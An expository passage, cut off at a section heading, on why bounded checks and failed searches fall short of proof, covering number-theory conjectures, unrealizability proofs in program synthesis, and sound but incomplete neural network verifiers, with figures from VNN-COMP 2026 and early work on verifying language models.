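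Some arithmetic overflow bugs appear only in large cases. Bounded checking also can't prove some true properties in practice. *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2017) gives the example of a short C program that adds 2 to a total n times and then asserts that the total equals n × 2 or is 0. A bounded model checker can show that its bound is large enough by adding and proving an assertion that the loop has finished. Doing this for the example program would require unrolling the loop 4,294,967,295 times.

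They state that the program's assertion always holds, but it doesn't. The total has 64 bits but n has only 32, so on ordinary machines C calculates n × 2 in 32 bits. When n is 2,147,483,648, the total is 4,294,967,296, but n × 2 overflows to 0, and the assertion fails. The assertion holds for every smaller n, so a bounded check of the first two billion cases would pass.

### Conjectures that held as far as anyone had checked

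Mathematicians have checked some conjectures in number theory much further than most engineers check software. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three.) Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, before anyone had found a counterexample. The smallest one, which Minoru Tanaka identified in 1980, is 906,150,257, so checking the first 900 million cases would have found no counterexample.

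The Mertens conjecture also concerns prime factors. Each whole number scores 0 if a square larger than 1 divides it. Otherwise, it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that for every n above 1, the sum of the scores from 1 to n lies strictly between −√n and √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without producing a specific counterexample. Greg Hurst later calculated the sum for every n up to 10^16 and found no violation. In *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, Seungki Kim and Phong Nguyen prove that one exists below about e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with more than eight quintillion digits. A check up to that number is therefore certain to find a violation, but no computer could carry it out case by case.

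The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, had an equally clean record and turned out to be true. It states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. In 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that all the zeros up to a certain height, more than 12 trillion, were on the line. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

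Theory had distinguished these conjectures better than the checks did. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that Pólya's and Mertens' conjectures would both require exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians had no reason to expect such relations, so they had grounds to doubt both conjectures long before anyone disproved them. A safety engineer can likewise look for reasons a system might behave differently beyond the bound, such as a counter that overflows or a buffer that fills up.

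Conjectures become famous partly because they survive early checks, and those that fail on small numbers are mostly forgotten, so these cases don't show that rules which hold in a billion cases usually fail later. Released software is selected in a similar way. Its developers have usually fixed the bugs that small tests expose, so the remaining bugs are more likely to need a long run or a large input. The small-case argument is therefore weakest for mature software, even if it holds for most bugs that programmers make.

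## "No program found" and proof that no program exists

Some safety questions are about whether a program exists, such as whether any script could break into a system or whether a simpler controller could do the same job. If a program synthesiser finds no such program, the question remains open unless the synthesiser can also prove that none exists.

In syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS), the engineer provides a specification of what the program must do and a grammar, which lists the building blocks it may use. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that returns the larger of two integers, x and y. If the grammar contains x, y, 0, 1, addition, comparisons and if-then-else, a synthesiser easily finds "if x > y then x else y". If it contains only x, y, 0, 1 and addition, no program in the grammar meets the specification,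 so the task is unrealizable. This smaller grammar still generates infinitely many programs, so trying them one at a time can't show that none works.

### Two searches in one loop

Many synthesisers use counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which alternates between a proposer and a checker:

1. The proposer looks for a program in the grammar that meets the specification on a small set of test inputs. If it proves that there is none, the loop stops with the verdict "unrealizable".
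2. The checker looks for any other input on which the proposed program violates the specification. If it proves that there is none, the loop returns the program.
3. If the checker finds such an input, the loop adds it to the test inputs and goes back to step 1.

With the addition-only grammar, a run might go like this:

| Round | New test input (x, y) | Proposed program | Input on which it fails |
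|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | x + 1 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | y | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | x + y | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | none | |

Every program in this grammar computes ax + by + c, where a, b and c are non-negative whole numbers. The input (0, 0) forces c to be 0, (0, 1) then forces b to be 1, and (1, 0) forces a to be 1. The program must therefore return 2 on (1, 1), where the right answer is 1. These four inputs rule out every program in the grammar, even though there are infinitely many.

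Both searches can fail. If the proposer gives up without ruling out the rest of the grammar, "none found" shows little. If the checker misses a counterexample, the loop may return a wrong program. But a weak checker can't cause a false "unrealizable", because a correct program would pass every test input, including any the checker found.

Some tools use a weak checker because no algorithm can check every program they might generate. Egolf and Tripakis (2026), in *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties*, describe Cataclyst, whose checker only searches for counterexamples. When it finds none, a theorem prover tries to prove the program correct and returns "QED" or "Unknown", but Cataclyst returns the program either way. It solved 59 of 60 tasks. The prover confirmed 39 of the programs automatically, and the other 20 were proved correct with human help. Still,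 a user who gets a new program and an "Unknown" knows only that the search found no counterexample. Similarly, a checker that searches only up to a bound cannot rule out violations beyond it.

### A loop that never ends

Even a perfect proposer and a perfect checker may never reach a verdict. *Automating Unrealizability Logic* (Nagy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that has to make x equal to y, where y can be any non-negative whole number. The grammar doesn't contain "x := y" and lets a program assign only constants to x, though the program can first test whether y equals some constant.

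Suppose the first test input is y = 3. The proposer offers "x := 3", and the checker finds that this fails for y = 5. The proposer then offers "if y = 5 then x := 5 else x := 3", which fails for y = 2. Another conditional fixes that. For every finite set of test inputs, some program fits, so the proposer can always offer a new candidate. But each program contains finitely many constants and fails when y is larger than all of them, so the checker can always find a counterexample. The loop therefore runs forever and never establishes that no program solves the task.

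Small changes to the task make the proof easy. *Unrealizability Logic* (Kim, D'Antoni and Reps, 2023) considers the task of leaving x unchanged, with a grammar that can assign constants but can't test anything. The inputs 1 and 2 require different constants, so these two inputs prove that no program exists. If the original example allowed negative values of y, the single input y = −1 would be enough to prove the same thing, because the grammar has no negative constants.

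No algorithm can decide for every SyGuS task whether a solution exists. However, *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (2026) presents a method that finds a program whenever a computable one exists. There is no limit on how long the method may take, so an unfinished run doesn't show that there is no program.

### When trying everything is enough

An exhaustive search can prove unrealizability if the grammar's programs fall into finitely many groups whose members behave alike. *Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2025) applies this idea to distributed protocols, the rules by which networked computers coordinate. Its tool, PolySemist, fills gaps in a partly written protocol. It treats two expressions as interchangeable if they have the same value in every situation from earlier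 counterexamples. For example, x and x + x are interchangeable as long as x has been 0 in all of those situations.

PolySemist tries one expression from each group and stops when none is left. Of 123 unrealizable tasks, it proved that no protocol existed for 80 and timed out on the other 43. Scythe, the best earlier tool, proved this for 16.

These results apply to a fixed number of computers. A protocol that works for three computers may fail for four, but if no way of filling the gaps works for three, none can work for every number of computers.

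### Turning the grammar into a program

When there are infinitely many groups, a proof has to cover them together. Hu and colleagues convert the question into one about a single nondeterministic program, meaning a program that makes arbitrary choices as it runs. For the addition-only grammar and the four test inputs, their tool, NOPE, writes a program that does the following:

1. It makes a series of arbitrary choices, each of which selects a rule of the grammar. Together they build one expression, such as x + 1.
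2. It evaluates this expression on all four test inputs.
3. It asserts that at least one of the four results is wrong.

Every expression in the grammar corresponds to some series of choices, so an expression that fitted all four inputs would produce a run that violates the assertion. If a verifier proves that the assertion always holds, the task is unrealizable. SeaHorn, the verifier that NOPE uses, proved this in half a second.

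The program has to use the same choices for all four inputs. Otherwise it could evaluate "y" on (0, 1) and "x" on the other three, and get every answer right even though no single expression does.

NOPE needs SeaHorn to be reliable only when it reports that the assertion always holds. If SeaHorn wrongly reports a possible violation, NOPE may miss a proof, but it won't produce a false one. SeaHorn made this error in some tests when the grammar included "not" and "and". The grammar could express the same programs without these two rules, and SeaHorn found the proof after the researchers removed them.

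Hu and colleagues tested NOPE on 132 benchmark variants, which they had made unrealizable by restricting the grammars. NOPE proved 59 of them unrealizable, while the existing solvers timed out. It succeeded on all 45 variants whose grammars lacked constants that a solution needs, but on only 14 of the 87 whose grammars allowed one fewer conditional or addition than a solution needs. The other 73 variants also had no solution, so NOPE's failure to prove unrealizability did not indicate that a program existed.

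### Reasoning about all outputs at once

*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (Hu, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2020) presents methods that calculate a description of every output the grammar's programs can produce on the test inputs. In one example, the program should compute 2x + 2, but the grammar only allows programs that start from 0 and add 3x any number of times. When x is 1, the right answer is 4 and the possible outputs are 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on. Since 4 is not among them, the task is unrealizable.

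For more complicated grammars, the description may be an over-estimate that includes outputs no program can produce. If the over-estimate contains no right answer, the task is unrealizable; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For linear integer arithmetic, with or without conditionals, the researchers showed how to calculate the outputs exactly, so it is decidable whether any such program fits a given finite set of inputs. Their tool, NAY, proved 70 of the 132 variants unrealizable, including all 59 that NOPE had proved.

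Neither tool can settle the task of making x equal to y, because both work with finitely many inputs. The rules of unrealizability logic, which Kim and colleagues designed for writing checkable proofs about infinite sets of programs, also allow infinitely many inputs. The proof for this task shows that every program in the grammar has a limit n such that x ends up below n, whatever y is:

- A program that assigns a constant c has the limit c + 1.
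- An if-then-else that chooses between two programs has the larger of their two limits.

The grammar builds all its programs in these two ways, so every program has a limit. When y equals that limit, x is smaller than y and the program fails.

The hard part is finding the statement about limits. Nagy and colleagues built a tool, WULDO, that constructs such proofs automatically. When they supplied these statements, it completed 29 of 33 proofs, including three that need infinitely many inputs. When it had to find the statements itself, it solved none of NOPE's 132 variants. They also found that the original logic can't prove as much about programs with loops as its designers had claimed. Existing proofs are still correct, because the error was about which true statements the rules can prove.

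### Language models as proposers

A language model can act as the proposer, often with good results. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) compared two models with cvc5, an SMT solver that can also synthesise programs. All 148 SyGuS tasks in the comparison have solutions.

| Proposer | Attempts per task | Solved | Existing solutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | one | 143 | 5 |
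| cvc5 | one run of up to 10 minutes | 137 | 11 |
| Qwen (32 billion parameters) | repeated for up to 10 minutes | 96 | 52 |

GPT-5 found ten programs that cvc5 missed, and cvc5 found four that both models missed. All three failed on one task. In two of Qwen's failures, the last program it proposed was correct, but time ran out before the checker examined it.

A model can make many attempts while trying very few distinct answers. In another set of tasks, on recursive functions, Qwen failed three times, after 179, 414 and 516 proposals that contained only 48, 7 and 2 distinct answers, respectively. Egolf and colleagues gave the model no feedback between attempts, which made repetition more likely. But even with feedback, a language model's search isn't exhaustive. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, point out that a conventional proposer can permanently exclude programs that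 fail on an earlier counterexample, whereas a language model may read the counterexample and later repeat the mistake.

AutoCedar uses a language model to write access-control policies, which determine who may do what in a system, and a verifier to check each policy against a target derived from written requirements. In tests with 200 tasks, it completed 197 policies, all of which passed. However, 19 of them differed from independently prepared reference policies, and for 17 of those, the target required the policy to allow requests that the reference denied. The verifier worked correctly, but a policy that meets a faulty target can still give access to people who should not have it.

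### Cheaper designs, attacks and safety certificates

What follows from a synthesis result depends on what the engineer was looking for:

| Looking for | Found and fully checked | None found | Proof that the grammar contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper design | the current design isn't the cheapest | open | the current design is the cheapest in the grammar |
| An attack | the system is vulnerable | open | no attack in the grammar works |
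| A safety certificate | the system is safe | open | the grammar is too limited; the system may still be safe |

An engineer can prove that a design is optimal by restricting the grammar to better designs and proving that the restricted task is unrealizable. NOPE proved in this way that finding the larger of two numbers takes at least one conditional, and that finding the largest of three takes at least two. It timed out trying to prove that the largest of four takes at least three, after collecting 17 test inputs. An existing synthesiser can find a program with three conditionals, but without the proof, calling it optimal would mean only that nobody had found a better one.

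The claim also depends on the grammar and the measure of cost. If the grammar included absolute values and halving, (x + y + |x − y|)/2 would give the larger of two numbers without a conditional.

An attack needs a carefully chosen specification. Suppose y is a lock's secret code, x is the code that a script enters, and scripts come from the grammar that can assign only constants. The proof about limits shows that no script in this grammar opens every lock. But for any particular lock, the script that assigns the right constant to x opens it. The lock's owner needs to know that no script opens that lock, which the proof doesn't show. The proof also doesn't apply to an attacker who can read y and copy it, because the grammar doesn't include such scripts.

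*Program Synthesis for Non-Linear Real Arithmetic* (2026) gives another example of an overly strict specification. For any real number x, the program must return a number y such that x² + y² lies between 0.9 and 1. cvc5 correctly reports that this is unrealizable, since no y works when x is 1 or more. But a suitable y exists for every x between −1 and 1. An attack that succeeds against most targets would likewise fail a specification that requires success against all of them.

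A safety certificate is often an inductive invariant, a statement that ordinary induction can prove and that rules out the violation. The short counter must never show 6, and "the counter never exceeds 4" was such an invariant for it. *Quokka* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes invariants for program loops. A verifier checks whether the proposed invariant holds and is enough to prove the property. If these checks are inconclusive, the system makes no claim about whether the property is true.

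Even a proof that no certificate exists in a given grammar doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Suppose the grammar can describe only whether the short counter's value is odd or even. The counter takes both odd and even values, so the only true statement available is that its value is odd or even, which doesn't exclude 6. The certificate task is unrealizable, but the counter is safe. Showing that a system is unsafe requires a violation or a proof that one exists.

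## Neural network verifiers that are sound but incomplete

Most neural network verifiers over-estimate the set of outputs a network can produce, much as a synthesis tool can over-estimate the outputs of the programs in a grammar to prove that none of them works. Researchers call this over-estimate a relaxation. If the relaxation contains no violation, the network has none either, so the verdict "holds" is sound. If the relaxation does contain a violation, the verdict is "unknown", because the network may be unable to produce the violating output.

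### Local robustness

Researchers mostly test verifiers on local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines an image classifier as locally robust at an image x₀, with correct label y₀, if it gives the label y₀ to every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than a radius ε. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so the verifier has to show that the score of y₀ stays above every other score for all of these images.

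Testing every image in the region is impossible in practice. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. With a radius of 2/255, each value can change by up to 2 in either direction, so the region contains up to 5^3072 images, a 2,148-digit number.

Exact reasoning about the whole region also takes a lot of computation. Most of these networks use the function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Kaulen and colleagues note that proving even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but every known exact method needs exponential time in the worst case.

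Exact verifiers face the same difficulty as SAT solvers. VNN-COMP 2026, the neural network contest, included a set of problems called SAT ReLU, in which each network encodes a SAT formula with three alternatives per clause and has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "x or not y or z", a neuron can compute ReLU(y − x − z), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true, when the inputs are all 0 or 1. Other neurons have to rule out the values in between, and they can do this by computing ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero, so a fast exact verifier would also be a fast SAT solver.

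### Three bounds on one small network

The same function, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) for x from −1 to 1, illustrates how verifiers work. Let the property be that y is at most 0.6. The output is 0 until x reaches 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1.

The cheapest method, interval bounds, calculates a lowest and a highest value for each quantity in turn:

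- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so −2 ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between −1 and 0.
- y therefore lies between −1 and 1.

The upper bound of 1 is above 0.6, so the verdict is "unknown". The output could reach 1 only if the first ReLU were 1 while the second was 0. But the first is 1 only when x is 1, and then the second is 0.5. Interval bounds lose the information that both depend on the same x.

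A linear relaxation keeps some of it by placing each ReLU between straight lines in x. For x from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2. ReLU(x − 0.5) is never below α(x − 0.5), where α is any slope from 0 to 1. This gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is a straight line, so its highest value is at one end of the range. It equals 1 − α at x = 1 and 3α at x = −1. The best choice is α = 1/4, which makes both 0.75. That is tighter than the interval bound but still above 0.6, so the verdict is again "unknown".

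The bound depends heavily on α. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a simple rule that sets α to 0 if a neuron's input can go further below zero than above it, and to 1 if the reverse is true. Here the second neuron's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so the rule sets α to 0. The resulting bound is 1, no better than with intervals. A verifier can instead adjust α step by step, using the methods that train neural networks. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor adjustment can prevent the verifier from finding a proof but can't produce a false one.

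Branch and bound splits the region and bounds each part separately. If the verifier splits at x = 0, both ReLUs are 0 in the left half, so y is 0. In the right half, ReLU(x) is exactly x, and the bound becomes x − 2α(x − 0.5). With α = 1/2, the bound is 0.5 for every x. So y stays below 0.6 in both halves, which proves the property.

Interval bounds can also prove the property, but a verifier that keeps halving the parts it can't settle needs six parts instead of two. If the property were that y is at most 0.5, interval bounds could never prove it by splitting the range of x, because any part from 0.5 to 0.5 + h has an interval bound of 0.5 + h, however small h is. The linear relaxation would still need only two parts.

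For ReLU networks, verifiers often split on neurons instead of inputs. A neuron's input is restricted to negative values in one branch and positive values in the other. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the network is linear in that branch and exact bounds are easy to compute. Branch and bound therefore reaches an answer eventually, but 50 undecided neurons can require 2^50 branches, more than a quadrillion.

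### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Without a split, no choice of lines would have lowered the example's bound past 0.75. The tightest convex region around a single ReLU is a triangle. At x = 0.5, the two triangles allow the first ReLU to be 0.75 and the second to be 0, so y can be 0.75. Even the most accurate relaxation that treats neurons one at a time fails to prove some true properties of ReLU networks, a limitation that *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) calls the single-neuron convex barrier.

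Methods that treat several neurons together can give tighter bounds. As x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 0.5)) moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) and then to (1, 0.5). Every possible pair lies in the triangle with these corners. The output y is the first number minus twice the second, so its highest value over the triangle is at a corner. The corners give 0, 0.5 and 0, so the bound is exactly 0.5. No splitting is needed because the triangle excludes the impossible pair (0.75, 0).

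The 2024 paper proves that relaxations of several neurons are also incomplete for ReLU networks in general. It gives two ways to make them complete, which are adding a moderate number of specially designed neurons to the network and splitting the input region into convex pieces. Adding neurons doesn't make single-neuron relaxations complete, and they need more pieces when the input region is split.

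Rewriting a network can also make verification harder. If a neuron's input stays on one side of zero throughout the region, the relaxation of that neuron is exact. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, produces an equivalent network in which fewer neurons have this property. Rewriting a network can therefore cause an "unknown" result even though the network still computes the same function.

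### Attacks can find violations but not rule them out

A gradient attack searches for a violation directly. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the region and calculates which small change to the input would push the network most towards a wrong answer. It takes a step in that direction, moves back into the region if it has left it, and repeats. When it stops making progress, it can restart from another random point.

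Suppose the property in the example were that y is at most 0.4, which is false near x = 0.5. An attack that starts at x = 0.2 climbs towards 0.5 and finds a violation. But an attack that starts below 0 cannot move, because the gradient there is zero. Half of all random starts fail in this way. With 20 independent starts, the chance that all of them fail is about one in a million. For a real network, we can't calculate this chance, because nobody knows what fraction of the starting points lead to a violation.

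Attacks have a good record on known violations. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports tests on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, in which the verifier α,β-CROWN ran a PGD attack before starting branch and bound. On all four sets of problems, the attack alone found a violation in every case known to contain one. This doesn't show that the attack finds every violation, because any that the attack and all the verifiers missed would be among the unsolved cases.

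SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems in VNN-COMP 2026, hides violations where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found valid violations in 45 of the problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool designed as a baseline, runs a PGD attack followed by linear relaxations, and it found none. A stronger attack might have done better, but concluding from SuperSimple's results that no violations existed would have been wrong for at least 45 problems.

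Kaulen and colleagues raise a related problem with adversarial training, in which developers train a network on the inputs that an attack finds. This makes the network much harder to attack, but it does not guarantee that the network is robust, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

### Proofs and attacks bracket the truth

In the small example, an attack finds an input where y is 0.5, and the linear relaxation proves that y never exceeds 0.75, so the true maximum is between 0.5 and 0.75. The relaxation proves any limit of 0.75 or more and the attack refutes any limit below 0.5, but neither shows whether the limit of 0.6 holds.

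The same reasoning applies to a set of test images. A network's robust accuracy is the percentage of images it classifies correctly and for which it is locally robust. Its certified accuracy is the percentage for which a verifier has proved this, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The upper bound is the percentage left after removing the images the network misclassifies or for which the search found a violation.

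Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers on 10,000 test images each. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and "wide" networks have more neurons per layer. The upper limit in the last column is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts.

| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Robust accuracy |
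|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

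The upper limits depend on how the remaining images are counted. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, 25.39% of the images were neither certified nor timed out. The network misclassified 14.63% of all images, and a misclassified image is itself a violation. If none of the misclassified images timed out, the network classified the other 10.76% correctly, but α,β-CROWN found a violation for each. Ladner and colleagues don't list violations separately, so this also assumes that no run ended without an answer for another reason, such as a lack of memory. Any such run would raise the upper limit.

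At a radius of 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide one's. The wide network could still be more robust, by as much as 8.6 points, because the ranges overlap. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so a lower figure can mean that a network is less robust or only that it is harder to verify.

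Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (4.99%) timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these tasks used nearly 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Better verifiers can narrow the ranges considerably, as König's tests on 2,500 CIFAR-10 questions show. The verifiers that ran on ordinary processors proved robustness in 26 cases and found violations in 946, so between 1% and 62% of the cases were robust. Those that ran on graphics processors proved robustness in 102 cases and found violations in 2,262, which narrowed the range to between 4% and 10%. When verifiers disagreed, König counted the property as holding, so the lower limits may be slightly too high.

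The proofs also apply only to the images tested. Extending the results from 10,000 test images to the photographs users will upload is a statistical inference, and it fails if those photographs are of a different kind.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make proofs easier by changing the network. In certified training, they add the verifier's bound to the training loss, so the network becomes easier to verify with bounds that take little compute. Kaulen and colleagues report that interval bounds give the best results, even though they are looser than linear bounds. Networks trained this way are usually far less accurate on unchanged images than networks trained in the ordinary way.

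Certified training has also sped up verification for a controller of a small four-rotor aircraft. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the network from certified training was five times faster to verify than the one from CEGIS, the loop of proposals and counterexamples from program synthesis.

Even these networks take a long time to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes trying interval bounds first, then two kinds of linear relaxation, and finally branch and bound for up to 400 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certifying the network still took about ten times as long as training it.

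A developer who chooses the network with the highest certified accuracy may therefore give up ordinary accuracy for easier proofs. That can be the right choice for a small component whose failure would be dangerous. The safety case should then report both accuracies, because misclassifying an image that nobody has attacked is also a failure.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 contained 3,373 problems. The table shows correct answers from the three leading tools and SuperSimple.

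| Tool | Violations found | Properties proved | Total | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months, using an AI coding tool, and it finished second.

SuperSimple got no correct answers on 8 of the 24 sets of problems. On the other 16, it found 1,007 violations and proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 1,087 violations and proved 1,607 properties. A basic attack found most of the known violations, but most of the proofs needed more than one pass of linear relaxation. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method. Attacks did well partly because one large, easy set of sentence classifiers supplied 662 of SuperSimple's violations. The α,β-CROWN team proposed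 two of the image sets after removing the cases that a basic linear relaxation could prove, and SuperSimple proved nothing on either set.

The winner's 93.8% is a poor predictor of how often a verifier will answer on a new network. Problems entered the regular track only if at least half the participants voted for them, and developers could adjust their tools to the problems in advance. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems chosen from the six classifiers above to cover a range of difficulty. No tool proved any property of a set of traffic sign classifiers whose internal values are restricted to +1 and −1, although α,β-CROWN found 36 violations in 45 problems.

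A verifier can also score highly because the regions it checks are small. One set of problems tests whether a classifier for indoor objects keeps its answer when a camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof at that scale is valid, but a robot's camera will shake by much more.

### The gap between these networks and language models

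The largest network in the contest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for it. Some of these properties allowed changes to a single pixel, and others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values. VGG16 has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG16.

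Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divide a network into parts. Their tool finds a set containing every possible output of the first part, then checks the second part for every input in that set. On 140 properties of seven networks, it verified nearly seven times as many as the best existing verifiers. The sets have to be tight, because any over-estimate in one part adds inputs to check in the next.

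Architecture matters as well as size. Language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different words. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If q and k each lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and at most k, so either one is a linear upper bound. The smaller of the two is a tighter bound but isn't linear. Liu and colleagues write it as q − ReLU(q − k), which lets them use the adjustable slope from ordinary networks. Replacing the ReLU with α(q − k) gives the bound (1 − α)q + αk, a weighted average that the verifier can adjust for each multiplication.

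They tested this on 1,400 tasks with small transformers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. For models with six layers, the method proved robustness over radii up to about 3.6 times as large as an earlier method's, but for models with a single layer the results were similar. Each task allowed only one word to change. The radius is a distance from the list of numbers that represents that word inside the model, so the proof covers a synonym only if its numbers are close enough to the original's.

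VNN-COMP 2026 also included two vision transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed every image for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a violation. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the remaining 200 at a radius of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, returned "holds" for all 200. Nobody produced a counterexample for any of the 77 that α,β-CROWN had not proved, so it is unknown whether ACT's verdicts on those were right.

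The contest's sentence classifiers are closer to a practical safety use, because such a network could filter messages before they reach a chatbot. Each has about 4,000 parameters and takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model produces from the sentence. The verifier checks a box of values that contains the numbers for a sentence and a set of its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving that 418 had no violation and finding one in each of the other 662. It analyzed only the classifier, not the language model, so its proofs don't cover a paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. Some points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 violations may be inputs that no user could type.

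A claim about a language model's behaviour on every prompt would be much harder to prove. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that if a sound verifier can only run the model, it must try every possible input in the worst case. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are around 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that examines the model's internal calculations can avoid trying inputs one by one, but it needs a set of prompts that can be described compactly, such as one sentence and its paraphrases.

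Recent work on GPT-2 covers one or two layers at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for attention in GPT-2's first two layers, using five text samples and 480 queries per setting. The linear relaxation CROWN gave tighter bounds than intervals on smaller models, but looser ones on GPT-2. A method's success on small networks may therefore be weak evidence of how it will perform on larger ones.

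*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's layers. Such a network represents a layer's values as a short list of features with readable labels, such as "pathogen". A safety auditor who relies on these labels needs the simplified network to stay close to the real layer, even when someone rephrases the prompt. Attacks give a lower bound on the largest difference between the two, and a verifier gives an upper bound.

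In GPT-2, both limits rise in later layers. A loose relaxation alone does not explain the increase, because the attacks also found larger differences. Retraining one of the simplified networks reduced its upper limit by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could identify only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features that were guaranteed to stay among the strongest under rephrasing. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since it changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

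Ladner and Althoff also obtained bounds for parts of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, but the verifiers don't yet scale to a whole language model. The bounds for each layer cover a region around the values that sampled paraphrases produced there. They could be joined into one proof only if everything that one layer can output fell inside the region checked for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the checked region was about five times too small.

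## Wrong "holds" verdicts and proofs that can be checked

A verifier whose method is sound in theory can still return "holds" when a violation exists. Its code may contain a bug, the deployed system may round numbers that the verifier treats as exact, or the verifier may have checked a different claim from the one the engineer intended. Certificates protect against only some of these errors.

### Bugs in neural network verifiers

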